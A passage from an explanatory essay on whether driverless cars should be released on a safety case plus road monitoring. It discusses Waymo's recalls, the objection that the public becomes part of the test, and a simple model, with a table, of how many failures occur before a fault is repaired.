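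A recall removes a fault from the whole fleet if engineers find the cause and have a working remedy. Companies can install software remedies quickly, and Waymo installed its school bus update in 12 days. But the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the Atlanta incident and the end of that update. An incomplete remedy prolongs exposure to the fault. Until engineers have a remedy, the company can withdraw its cars from the affected roads, as Waymo did with freeways.

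### Should the public meet the untested scenarios?

People who think a safety case with monitoring is enough can point out that nobody can list every scenario. A regulator who required a complete list would keep every driverless car off the road, even one much safer than human drivers. Developers will also discover some types of scenario only through extensive real driving. On this view, a developer should release the car once a careful argument and the available evidence show that the risk is acceptable, then correct faults as they appear.

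A more optimistic version is that good results in known scenarios carry over to unknown ones. In slides for the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, Balcombe (2020) states that, with sufficient coverage, one can expect a system to react effectively in the remaining scenarios. The evidence for this is poor, since for most of the systems Li and colleagues tested, good results did not carry over even from harder to easier cases of the same scenario type.

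The objection is that pedestrians and other drivers become part of the test without agreeing to it. The manufacturer writes the safety case, chooses most of the scenarios and holds most of the data, while the authority makes spot checks. Monitoring helps only after the first failure, when somebody may already have been hurt. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, takes a position between the two in the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), welcoming the UN rules but regarding them as the beginning of a regulatory framework, not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

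How much weight the objection deserves depends partly on how many failures occur before a repair. In a simple model, a fault causes $r$ failures per mile, someone notices each failure with probability $d$, and the company then needs $T$ weeks for the repair while its fleet drives $m$ miles a week. The expected number of failures is

$$N = \frac{1}{d} + r\,m\,T.$$

The first term is the number of failures up to and including the first one somebody notices, and the second is the number during the repair. The table uses one failure per 1.5 million miles and an eight-week repair.

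| Kind of failure | Chance that someone notices it | Miles per week | Failures before the repair is complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 100% | 2 million | 12 |
| Illegal pass | 10% | 2 million | 21 |
| Illegal pass, with 5% of the fleet | 10% | 100,000 | 11 |

Better monitoring reduces the first term, and a smaller fleet, a faster repair or withdrawing the cars reduces the second. If one illegal pass in a thousand leads to a serious crash, 21 illegal passes carry a risk of about 2%, which a regulator might reasonably accept. But if each failure kills someone, at least one person dies before monitoring can alert the company.

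The model also assumes that the same fault keeps causing failures. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds of surprise, almost every failure is the first of its kind, so fixing the fault behind it prevents few later failures. A developer who relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence before release that the vehicle's unknown faults are few or mostly harmless.
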